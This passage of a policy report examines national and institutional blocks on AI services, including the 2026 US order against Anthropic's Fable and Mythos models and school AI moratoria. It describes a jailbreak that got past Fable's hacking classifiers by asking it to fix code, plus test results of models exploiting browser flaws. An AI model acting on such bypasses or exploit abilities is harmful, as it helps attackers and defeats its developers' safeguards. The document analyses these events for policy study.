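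Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the companies obeyed the order only in part. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had already downloaded it could still use it, and the website still worked. The order may have deterred new users, but it did little to stop people who already had the app, and it could do little about the copies of DeepSeek's open-weight model that other firms run.

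DeepSeek then reached an agreement with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, which also protects consumers. In June 2025 the authority began investigating whether the company adequately warned users that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek had shown users only a generic notice that they were using an AI system, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. In December the authority closed the case after accepting binding commitments from the company, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI* (2026). It settled similar cases with two other AI companies, Mistral and NOVA AI, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*.

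DeepSeek had denied being subject to European law, but within a year it was making promises to an Italian authority. It probably did so because adding clearer warnings to a website costs little, while satisfying the Garante might have meant changing how it collects and stores data. The negotiation also suggests that Italians were still using the chatbot, since the authority would otherwise have had little reason to bargain over what DeepSeek told them.

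### Three countries block Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In January 2026 people were using it to turn pictures of women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia the next day, the first countries to do so (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. All three governments presented the blocks as lasting only until xAI and X complied with local law and introduced stronger safeguards, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore.

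Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that the Philippines and Indonesia had also restored access. But Indonesia's block seems to have lasted about three weeks. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reported that an Indonesian official, Alexander Sabar, announced the return only on 1 February.

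X had given Indonesia a written commitment to improve the service and prevent abuse. APSN (2026) reported Sabar as saying that the company had introduced "layered" measures and that the commitment was "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". According to Marketing-Interactive, the ministry promised to keep checking the measures and to block Grok again if it found violations. Indonesia therefore restored the service partly on trust. The threat of another block gave X a reason to keep its word only if officials kept testing Grok after news coverage faded.

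The blocks cannot fully explain whatever xAI changed, because governments in Europe and elsewhere had also condemned the images, and some had opened inquiries. No one seems to have measured how many people in the three countries kept using Grok.

Even a perfect block would have given limited protection, because someone in a country without one could still use Grok to make a sexualised picture of a Malaysian woman and post it online. Only a change to Grok itself could stop that, so Malaysia had more to gain from getting xAI to make one than from cutting off every Malaysian user.

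### When the supplier leaves and its rivals stay

Some suppliers leave a market rather than comply with its rules. By January 2026, 25 American states had laws requiring websites with adult content to check visitors' ages, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court had upheld one of these laws in June 2025. Aylo, which operates Pornhub and two other large sites, responded to the laws by blocking its own sites in more than twenty states. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and Reddit that had to consider these laws, notes that Aylo made an exception for Louisiana, where it stayed and checked ages through the state's digital identity app. The app may have made compliance cheap enough to be worthwhile, though Aylo may have had other reasons for staying.

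A visitor who loses access to Pornhub can easily move to a site that ignores the law, or to Reddit's adult forums, which the state laws do not cover. The number of states that Aylo has left therefore does not show how much less pornography children see. Web search data can show whether interest is moving from one site to another, but not how old the searchers are. If teenagers move to sites with weaker rules about what people may upload, the law could leave them worse off.

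Blocks on pornographic sites are only loosely comparable to blocks on general-purpose chatbots. Pornographic sites are free and much alike, so visitors lose little by switching. Few companies can supply a leading AI model, and someone who depends on ChatGPT may prefer disguising their location to using a worse chatbot. Blocking one leading model will therefore probably send fewer people to obscure suppliers than blocking Pornhub would, as long as major rivals obey the same rules.

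The comparison is closer for narrow tools that a small company can run. Solomon describes a growing market in cheap face searches open to anyone. PimEyes, one of the better-known suppliers, is believed to be registered in Belize and denies that it processes biometric data. Others operate anonymously and take payment in cryptocurrency. If a country drove out a face search company that cooperated with regulators, the company's customers could soon find one that did not. "Nudification" apps probably raise the same problem.

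### Why a leaky block can still work

A foreign developer deciding whether to comply will compare the cost of complying with the revenue it would lose to a block. Suppose a country's users are worth €10 million a year to the developer, and the changes the regulator wants would cost €2 million a year. If the developer refuses and the block is perfect, it loses the full €10 million. If users who bring in 60 per cent of the revenue get round the block, it still loses €4 million, so complying is cheaper. Refusing becomes the better choice only if the users who get round the block bring in more than 80 per cent of the revenue. That is a high threshold, especially if many of the paying customers are businesses whose own rules forbid getting round the block.

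The same calculation explains why Clearview ignored European regulators. It says it has no European customers, so even a perfect block would cost it nothing. Aylo presumably decided that age checks would cost more than most of the states were worth. OpenAI and xAI had many users to win back and could do so by changing their products. This explanation comes from a few well-known cases, and companies rarely publish the figures needed to test it, but it fits those cases better than the claim that governments can never make foreign suppliers comply.

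A small country has less leverage when it threatens to block a service, because the developer would lose less revenue. A developer might spend almost as much on an age-check system for Malta as on one for Germany, while earning far less in Malta. Small countries can make up for this by acting together, or by asking for changes that a larger market already requires. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within a week of one another, so xAI had more to lose than if only one of them had blocked it.

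Evasion of a block matters much less once the supplier complies. Italians who had got round the ChatGPT block had no reason to continue after 28 April, and they then used the changed service like everyone else. Four weeks of evasion may be acceptable to a regulator that wants lasting changes.

Blocking a foreign AI service encourages the supplier to cooperate only if the supplier can get the block lifted through its own actions. OpenAI could write a privacy policy and add a form within weeks. If Italy had instead suspended all chatbots until researchers knew how they affect children, no developer could have met the condition by itself. Each would have lost its Italian business whether or not it cooperated, so it would have had little reason to spend money on helping. The government would then have had to rely on the threat of fines and on the block itself, so every user who got around the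 block would have made the moratorium less effective.

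## Cloud providers and model developers as the point of control

Italy and Indonesia had to bargain with foreign companies because they could only block access from their own territory. A government has much more power over a developer based in its own country. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and less than five hours later the models were unavailable to all users worldwide.

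The order worked so fast because both models were hosted, and with hosted models, a few companies can cut off a great many users. But the cloud also helps people get around a ban, because they can rent a machine in another country and run the banned tool there. eeNews Europe describes the same problem with advanced chips. A customer can rent time on restricted chips in a third country and use them over the internet, so no one has to ship a chip.

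### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Fable 5 was for the general public and had smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that blocked requests that looked like hacking.

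Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past these safeguards, and told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and the officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

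Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but it did not do so. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

The order covered foreign students and workers in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, because under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality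 in real time. Checking its business customers would not have been enough either, since an American company may employ Canadians.

A developer could have kept serving Americans if it had recorded its users' nationality, but that would have required collecting identity documents from an enormous number of people.

### The dispute over the evidence

The public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had taken the problem seriously.

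Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. This turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same demonstration.

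Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic, but most of it came from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report. The government published nothing that outsiders could check. It may also have had other reasons for acting. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If officials were mainly worried about that, the argument over Amazon's jailbreak was largely irrelevant.

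The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale would be useful, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and all four companies would be judged by it.

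### A return without a fixed condition

On the day of the order, an official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Less than a week later, the press reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build.

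The government eventually accepted much less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A written condition for lifting the restriction might have let the company start this work on the first day. Instead, its engineers travelled to Washington, and the first talks ended without agreement.

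Access returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about Mythos access for its foreign partners. It also promised to let officials test its most advanced models before release.

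The order also influenced other developers. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. An executive order issued earlier that month had made government testing voluntary and, as Perez points out, stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. But one person familiar with the June events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

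### Is an answer from a chatbot an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. Unlike hardware sold abroad, a model on an American server never leaves the country.

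The law firm Mayer Brown describes the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule covering items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. That rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries, including close allies.

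The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because people can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as a deemed export.

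Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build a cyberattack tool. But to justify blocking every answer on those grounds, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was the fact in dispute.

### Where the users went

The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, added up the text that users sent to each company's models in June. The table gives some of the companies' shares of the total.

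| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (release and order) | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

According to the article, Z.ai, a Chinese developer, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. That is possible, but Z.ai released a cheap and capable new model, GLM-5.2, four days after the order and would probably have gained users without it. MiniMax lost 4.3 percentage points between the second and last columns, more than Anthropic's 3.1, although no government had restricted its models.

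Total traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 24 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the first week to 32 trillion in the last. Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion, even with its two best models offline. Many Fable users may have gone back to the company's older models, which the order did not cover.

Businesses did not leave in large numbers either. In July, 43.5 per cent of the American businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic, up 1.1 points from June, according to its *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that the order slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June but that growth then recovered. By August, Fable's high price was putting customers off more than fear of another order did. Foreign customers had more reason to leave, but none of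 these figures shows them separately.

Whether a switch to another model counts as leakage depends on what the government feared. If it feared hacking abilities that only Fable had, a programmer who moved to GLM-5.2 lost access to them, so the switch was not leakage. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the order did not stop the activity, because anyone could continue it with Kimi.

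### When the supplier refuses

Suppliers sometimes stop a use of AI themselves. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the two sides could not agree. The administration then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. It also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept contractors from using the models in their work for the Pentagon. Herrera and Nolan report that no American business had received this label before. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

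This expensive precautionary refusal kept Anthropic's models out of uses the company considered too dangerous, but it could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing those uses by other means. The Pentagon could look for a developer with fewer objections, or run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no supplier sets the terms. One supplier's refusal therefore stops an activity only if its rivals also refuse or their models are too weak for the job.

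A supplier also has to watch its customers to enforce a refusal. Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this hurt its relations with customers. Even a supplier that watches closely may be unable to tell whether a request to summarise messages comes from a market researcher or a spy.

A developer can refuse a private customer much more easily than it can refuse the Pentagon, which could punish Anthropic for refusing. A private customer that loses access usually has only its contract to rely on. Before the June order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic said it complied quickly. News reports identified the customer as a South Korean company that officials suspected of links to China. That company said there was "no basis" for the suspicion.

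### Checking who the customer is

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Banks already have similar "know your customer" duties. The proposal came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

The proposed checks would apply, for example, if a company in Singapore wanted to rent thousands of American-owned chips through a local reseller.

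1. **Identity.** The provider and its foreign resellers must run a customer identification programme. The reseller collects information about the Singapore company and verifies who it is before letting it use the chips.
2. **Reporting.** The provider must tell the department if it has "knowledge" of a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Under this test, described in Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge includes being aware that such training is highly probable. A provider cannot escape the duty by deliberately not looking.
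3. **Restriction or suspension.** The department can set conditions on the customer's account or prohibit the provider from serving it. It can do the same to customers from certain foreign jurisdictions.

The identity check would let a provider suspend one customer without cutting off everyone else, but a front company with genuine papers might still pass. The reporting duty has a larger gap. It covers training a model but not running a finished one, so someone could rent a server to run a banned chatbot without triggering a report.

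The proposal would also have been little help to Anthropic in June, because it covers companies that rent computing power, not the people who use a chatbot. A cloud provider might know that a law firm is American without knowing the nationality of a trainee there who uses the chatbot.

A March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the Commerce Department's know-your-customer rule for cloud providers as proposed (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024). The department does not treat cloud computing as an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), so a company that cannot legally import an advanced American chip can often rent one abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill in Congress, would let the department require a licence for such use. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It was still a bill on 25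 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The law looked inconsistent that month. The department was requiring a license for a Canadian to query Fable, yet the bill's Senate sponsors had said it had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced chips remotely to train AI (Senator McCormick's office (2025)).

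### Models that nobody can recall

None of these controls works on a model that people run on their own hardware. The model's size largely determines how many people can do that. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop in November 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1.4 terabytes at the same compression, so most people will use it through a hosting company.

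An open-weight model can have many hosts. After Fable went offline, the coding company Kilo published *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, which recommended MiniMax M3, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. The article listed three other companies that already offered M3 and noted that customers could also run it themselves. An order against MiniMax alone would leave these copies running. The think tank CEPA argues that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. This claim is true of a small model that runs on a laptop, but too strong for one that most people can reach only through a few large hosts.

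Open-weight models were still behind the best hosted ones in the summer of 2026, so stopping a hosted model could still keep some abilities out of reach. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how British and American government testers compared K3, an open-weight model, with leading American models. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest hosted models exploited an average of 20 flaws fully enough to run any code, while K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest hosted models did so in six or seven.

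The testers had switched off the hosted models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found these models less helpful for hacking than the scores suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable, but K3's developer cannot do the same for copies on other people's machines.

A government that stops a hosted model gains time only until open-weight models can do the same things. Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap between hosted and open-weight models is narrowing. They compare the problem with American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. The US government had largely dismantled those controls by 2000. The comparison works well for models that fit on a laptop, but less well for very large models, which are harder to copy than encryption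 was and useless without expensive hardware.

Stopping hosted models may also encourage users to switch to open ones. In the 1990s the United States deliberately made GPS signals less accurate for civilians and kept the ability to cut them off in a crisis. Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo. After June 2026, foreign companies have a similar reason to keep open-weight models ready on their own servers. If many do so, the next American order will miss more people, including those it is most important to reach.

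### Public services and the right to appeal

Government users in allied countries were among those who lost access in June. Woodward and Rogoyski write that these users had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. Ordinary plans for a supplier's failure did not help much, because they are written for a supplier that is trying to restore the service and is free to do so. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

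A foreign hospital in that position would have had almost nowhere to appeal, because Anthropic could not lawfully make an exception for it and the Commerce Department had published no criteria that the hospital could claim to meet. An American customer could at least sue. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable and had employees in Canada, did so on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. A short stop can easily end before a judge rules on it. The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and even the quick injunction that the drilling companies in Louisiana won in 2010 took 25 days.

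The government also had informal power over the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open conflict with the administration, or the risk of another shutdown, could have hurt the sale. A developer in that position may accept a weak order even if its customers would want it to fight. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use access restrictions as political leverage, so the public should judge those restrictions on more than technical grounds.

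Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. Perez would add an emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud services, so that an authority could stop a dangerous system even if its developer did not cooperate. Such a power would need strong safeguards, because a hospital may keep its records on the same cloud account as its AI tools. At a minimum, the authority should give its reasons to the people it cuts off and let essential services ask for a temporary exemption within hours.

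Public bodies can also protect themselves by keeping a second supplier or running an open-weight model on their own machines. A second American supplier would have been enough in June, when the order covered only one company, but not if the US government had restricted every leading developer. A model on the hospital's own servers would keep working in both cases, even if the hospital's own government later ordered the developer to withdraw it.

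## Refusal by schools, employers and professions

Most schools and professions that have refused AI worry about its effect on their pupils or patients, about skills people may lose, or about supporting an industry they think does wrong. These worries remain even when everyone else uses the tool. A less common reason for a school to refuse is to avoid building its lessons around a chatbot that the supplier may withdraw. Whatever the reason, a refusal is harder to maintain than to announce, because anyone with a phone can keep using the tool unseen.

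### Reasons to refuse what others use

A therapist's duties to each patient don't weaken because patients elsewhere are talking to chatbots. It is harder to judge whether a tool serves the person it is for. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman suggested that designers judge when a technology is inappropriate by asking whether a low-tech approach could work equally well, whether the technology would cause more harm than the situation it addresses, and whether it solves the problem itself or only a version of it that a computer can handle.

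The last question is especially useful for schools. A teacher who sets an essay wants pupils to learn to build an argument, and the essay is only evidence that they have. A chatbot can produce the essay without the pupil learning anything. The answer is less clear for therapy. A chatbot gives a lonely man conversation but may leave him just as alone, whereas it might help someone practise a breathing exercise at three in the morning. The questions therefore work best when applied to particular uses, and the answers seldom justify refusing a general-purpose tool altogether.

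A second argument concerns skills and understanding. In *On the indiscriminate adoption of AI*, Trotta (2025) argues that researchers should restrain their use of AI because academia aims to advance knowledge for humans. On this view, a discovery that nobody understands is a poor substitute for one that somebody does. The argument is persuasive in cosmology, but less so in medicine, where most patients would accept a cure that nobody could explain.

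Other people refuse because they don't want to take part in a wrong. Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, compare AI with tobacco, combustion engines and social media, and say that scientists now regret their "involvement or apathy" in those cases. An open letter to Dutch universities, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), asks them to reconsider any direct financial relationships with AI companies. Not wanting to take part in a wrong is a reason to refuse even if refusing has no effect.

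Refusal can also preserve an alternative for other people. If a few schools go on teaching without AI, their teachers will still know how, and other schools can learn from them if chatbots turn out to harm children. Only some schools have to refuse for this to work, so the argument can't show that all of them should.

### What refusal costs, and who pays

Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025), a reply written with ChatGPT, objects mainly that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical. It argues that careful use can speed up learning and make education more equal. Downes (2025) argues that Guest and colleagues have the wrong target and would do better to defend university values such as openness and responsibility directly. That advice is sensible, but a university still has to decide whether to buy the software, and its values are of little use if they don't affect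 that decision.

The argument about equality is strongest against school bans. If a school blocks chatbots on its laptops, a pupil with a computer and a paid subscription at home keeps the tool, and a poorer classmate may not. This is unfair to the classmate only if the tool helps. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that some studies found that personalised AI tutors improve learning, while others linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. The argument is therefore good for AI tutors but weak for AI essay writing, which may harm the pupil who has unlimited access at home.

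A duty to pupils or patients can also require using a tool, if it works better than what they have now. A lecturer who gives up AI in her own research bears most of the loss herself, but when a school board refuses a tool, children may lose a benefit. The board therefore needs evidence about those children and can't rely on its members' consciences.

The objection that refusal changes nothing is fair when applied to the lecturer, unless she refuses because she objects to taking part, but it is less fair when applied to a large buyer. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a group that campaigns for caution about AI in schools, argues that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*). Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University hopes that a pause will produce some ideas for building safe school products.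 But she would rather leave the decision to individual schools or communities, and a single school has much less influence over a supplier than all of New York does.

### From the 2023 blocks to the 2026 moratoria

*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT from its schools in December 2022 and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks the next month. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. But by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. New York's block had never covered the phones and home computers that pupils use for much of their homework.

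In March 2026 New York proposed guidelines that sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colours. Almost all use by pupils was yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. Many parents wanted a moratorium instead. Haimson had already collected signatures for one in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, citing concerns about privacy, thinking skills, creativity and the environment. Fordham (2026) reported that 29 members of the city council called for an immediate pause in June. The new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

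On 2 September New York City suspended generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14, for one school year. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It exempts career programmes such as computer science, pupils learning English, and disabled pupils who need assistive technology. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons.

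Later the same day, Los Angeles announced its own one-year moratorium for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils. Until then, pupils aged 13 or over who had taken a course in digital citizenship could use approved tools, according to K-12 Dive. LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026) reports that the district now blocks AI on the devices it issues, but that nothing stops pupils from using their own.

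Other districts have followed or may follow. In October the school board of Frederick County, Maryland, voted 6–1 to ban pupils in every grade from using AI (Rajaee, 2026, *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use*). It had introduced Google's Gemini only weeks earlier, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026), so there was probably little established use to end. About half the candidates in Chicago's November school board election had pledged to support a three-year moratorium (Sequeira, 2026, *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use*).

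The 2023 blocks were easy to drop because they had few organised defenders. Coalitions of parents, teachers and pupils support the new ones, and Mills Rodrigo expects those groups to fight any reversal. Their resistance should help the moratoria last the year, but it could also make them hard to lift if the evidence turns out to favour AI.

### What a school can switch off

New York is discontinuing 38 programs or disabling their AI features. The city didn't name them, and Samuels acknowledged that there may be more, because companies keep adding AI to software that schools already have (Gould, 2026, *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*). He wants suppliers to tell the city when they add AI. Michael Mulgrew, the head of the teachers' union, warned against leaving teachers to find out whether a program breaks the rules.

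Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein that generative AI is now hard to separate from ordinary software. It suggests layouts in presentation programs, translates for pupils who are learning English, and writes the summary at the top of a Google search. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with those summaries, but pupils can't ignore an answer they have already read. Lee thinks a school "ban" means, in practice, turning off chatbots and tools that write the essay or solve the maths problem. This is narrower than the announcements suggest, but it covers the uses that most directly replace a pupil's own work.

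### Will New York learn anything?

New York's moratorium has an end date and includes a way to gather evidence. A coalition of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and experts will study the effects and publish recommendations. Up to 50,000 high school pupils can also try five AI programs under a trained teacher's supervision.

The moratorium covers younger children, but the trials are in schools for teenagers. Pupils will use Quill, a reading and writing program, for at most 15 minutes a week, or nine hours over a 36-week year. Even excellent results would do little to show whether an eight-year-old should have a chatbot. The trials also had not started by early October, which leaves less than a full school year to collect data.

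Any high school can apply for a trial, and officials choose among the applicants. Schools that apply are probably more enthusiastic about AI than the rest, so comparing them with the others would be misleading. The city could easily fix this by choosing applicants at random and comparing the schools it chose with those it turned down. It would also have to decide in advance what counts as success. The campaigners who wanted the moratorium already complain that the policy lacks measures for evaluating the tools.

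For younger children, the best available comparison may be with similar districts that didn't pause. The comparison would be rough, because many children in both kinds of district use chatbots at home.

### When hidden use is worse than permitted use

An employer that bans chatbots has the same problem as a school, and its staff may have a stronger motive to hide their use. If a chatbot saves an hour a day and the ban leaves the workload unchanged, staff who obey the ban go home later. The employer also can't supervise hidden use. Staff put confidential documents into personal accounts that no contract with the supplier covers, and nobody knows which work needs an extra check.

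Suppose the staff of a company would use a chatbot for 1,000 documents a month if allowed, and 20 of those documents would contain a serious error. If chatbots are allowed and staff label the documents, a reviewer who knows what to look for catches three-quarters of the errors, and five get through. If the company bans chatbots and 60 per cent of the use continues in secret, there are only 12 errors, but ordinary checks catch a quarter of them, so nine get through. On these figures, and ignoring the mistakes people make without AI, the ban reduces the number of errors that get through only if less than a third of the use continues.

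This result depends on the company carrying out the review. If it permits chatbots but checks their work no more carefully than anything else, 15 errors get through, more than under the leaky ban. Permission may also increase use. If staff use the chatbot for 2,000 documents instead of 1,000, 10 errors get through even with the review. The usual argument that people will use AI anyway is therefore incomplete, because an employer also has to show that it will supervise the use it permits.

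An employer needs an estimate of hidden use to know which case it is in, but staff who fear for their jobs will not answer honestly. Percentages from published surveys mean little unless the reader knows the question's wording, the sponsor and the sample. A question about using AI "without approval" counts people whose employer has no policy as well as people who broke one. A sponsor that sells monitoring software has an interest in a higher number, and an online sample may include too many people who like computers.

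An employer can better estimate how many employees break its ban by using an old survey method for sensitive questions. Each employee tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" incriminates nobody. If 60 per cent say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent have broken the rule. The coin adds noise, and with 1,000 employees the margin of error is about six points either way. That is accurate enough for a company to tell whether its ban is mostly working, if staff trust the method.

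### Limits on AI therapy

Professions can enforce a refusal in a way most employers can't, because members who break the rules can lose their licences. Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed the first state laws on AI therapy in 2025, according to *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), a guide for practitioners. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026, not including Utah.

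The Illinois law lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but not to make therapeutic decisions. California's Senator Padilla, who wrote the chatbot toy moratorium, proposed a similar bill that would let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). Therapists can accept such a rule fairly easily, because it lets them use AI for paperwork without letting it take over the treatment of patients.

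Therapists' support for the law is weak evidence that patients benefit, since therapists also gain when it keeps out a cheap competitor, though that doesn't make the law wrong. A ban does little good if someone who can't afford a therapist turns instead to a chatbot that never claimed to be one. Martina Meijer, a New York teacher, told Mills Rodrigo that even adults rely on chatbots as a form of free therapy.

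There is little sign that the Illinois therapy law is being used against chatbot companies. In October 2026 the state's attorney general joined 39 others in a filing in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, whose chatbot characters include some that present themselves as therapists. They raised safety and privacy concerns and asked for protections for children and for users' private conversations in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The filing did not enforce the therapy law.

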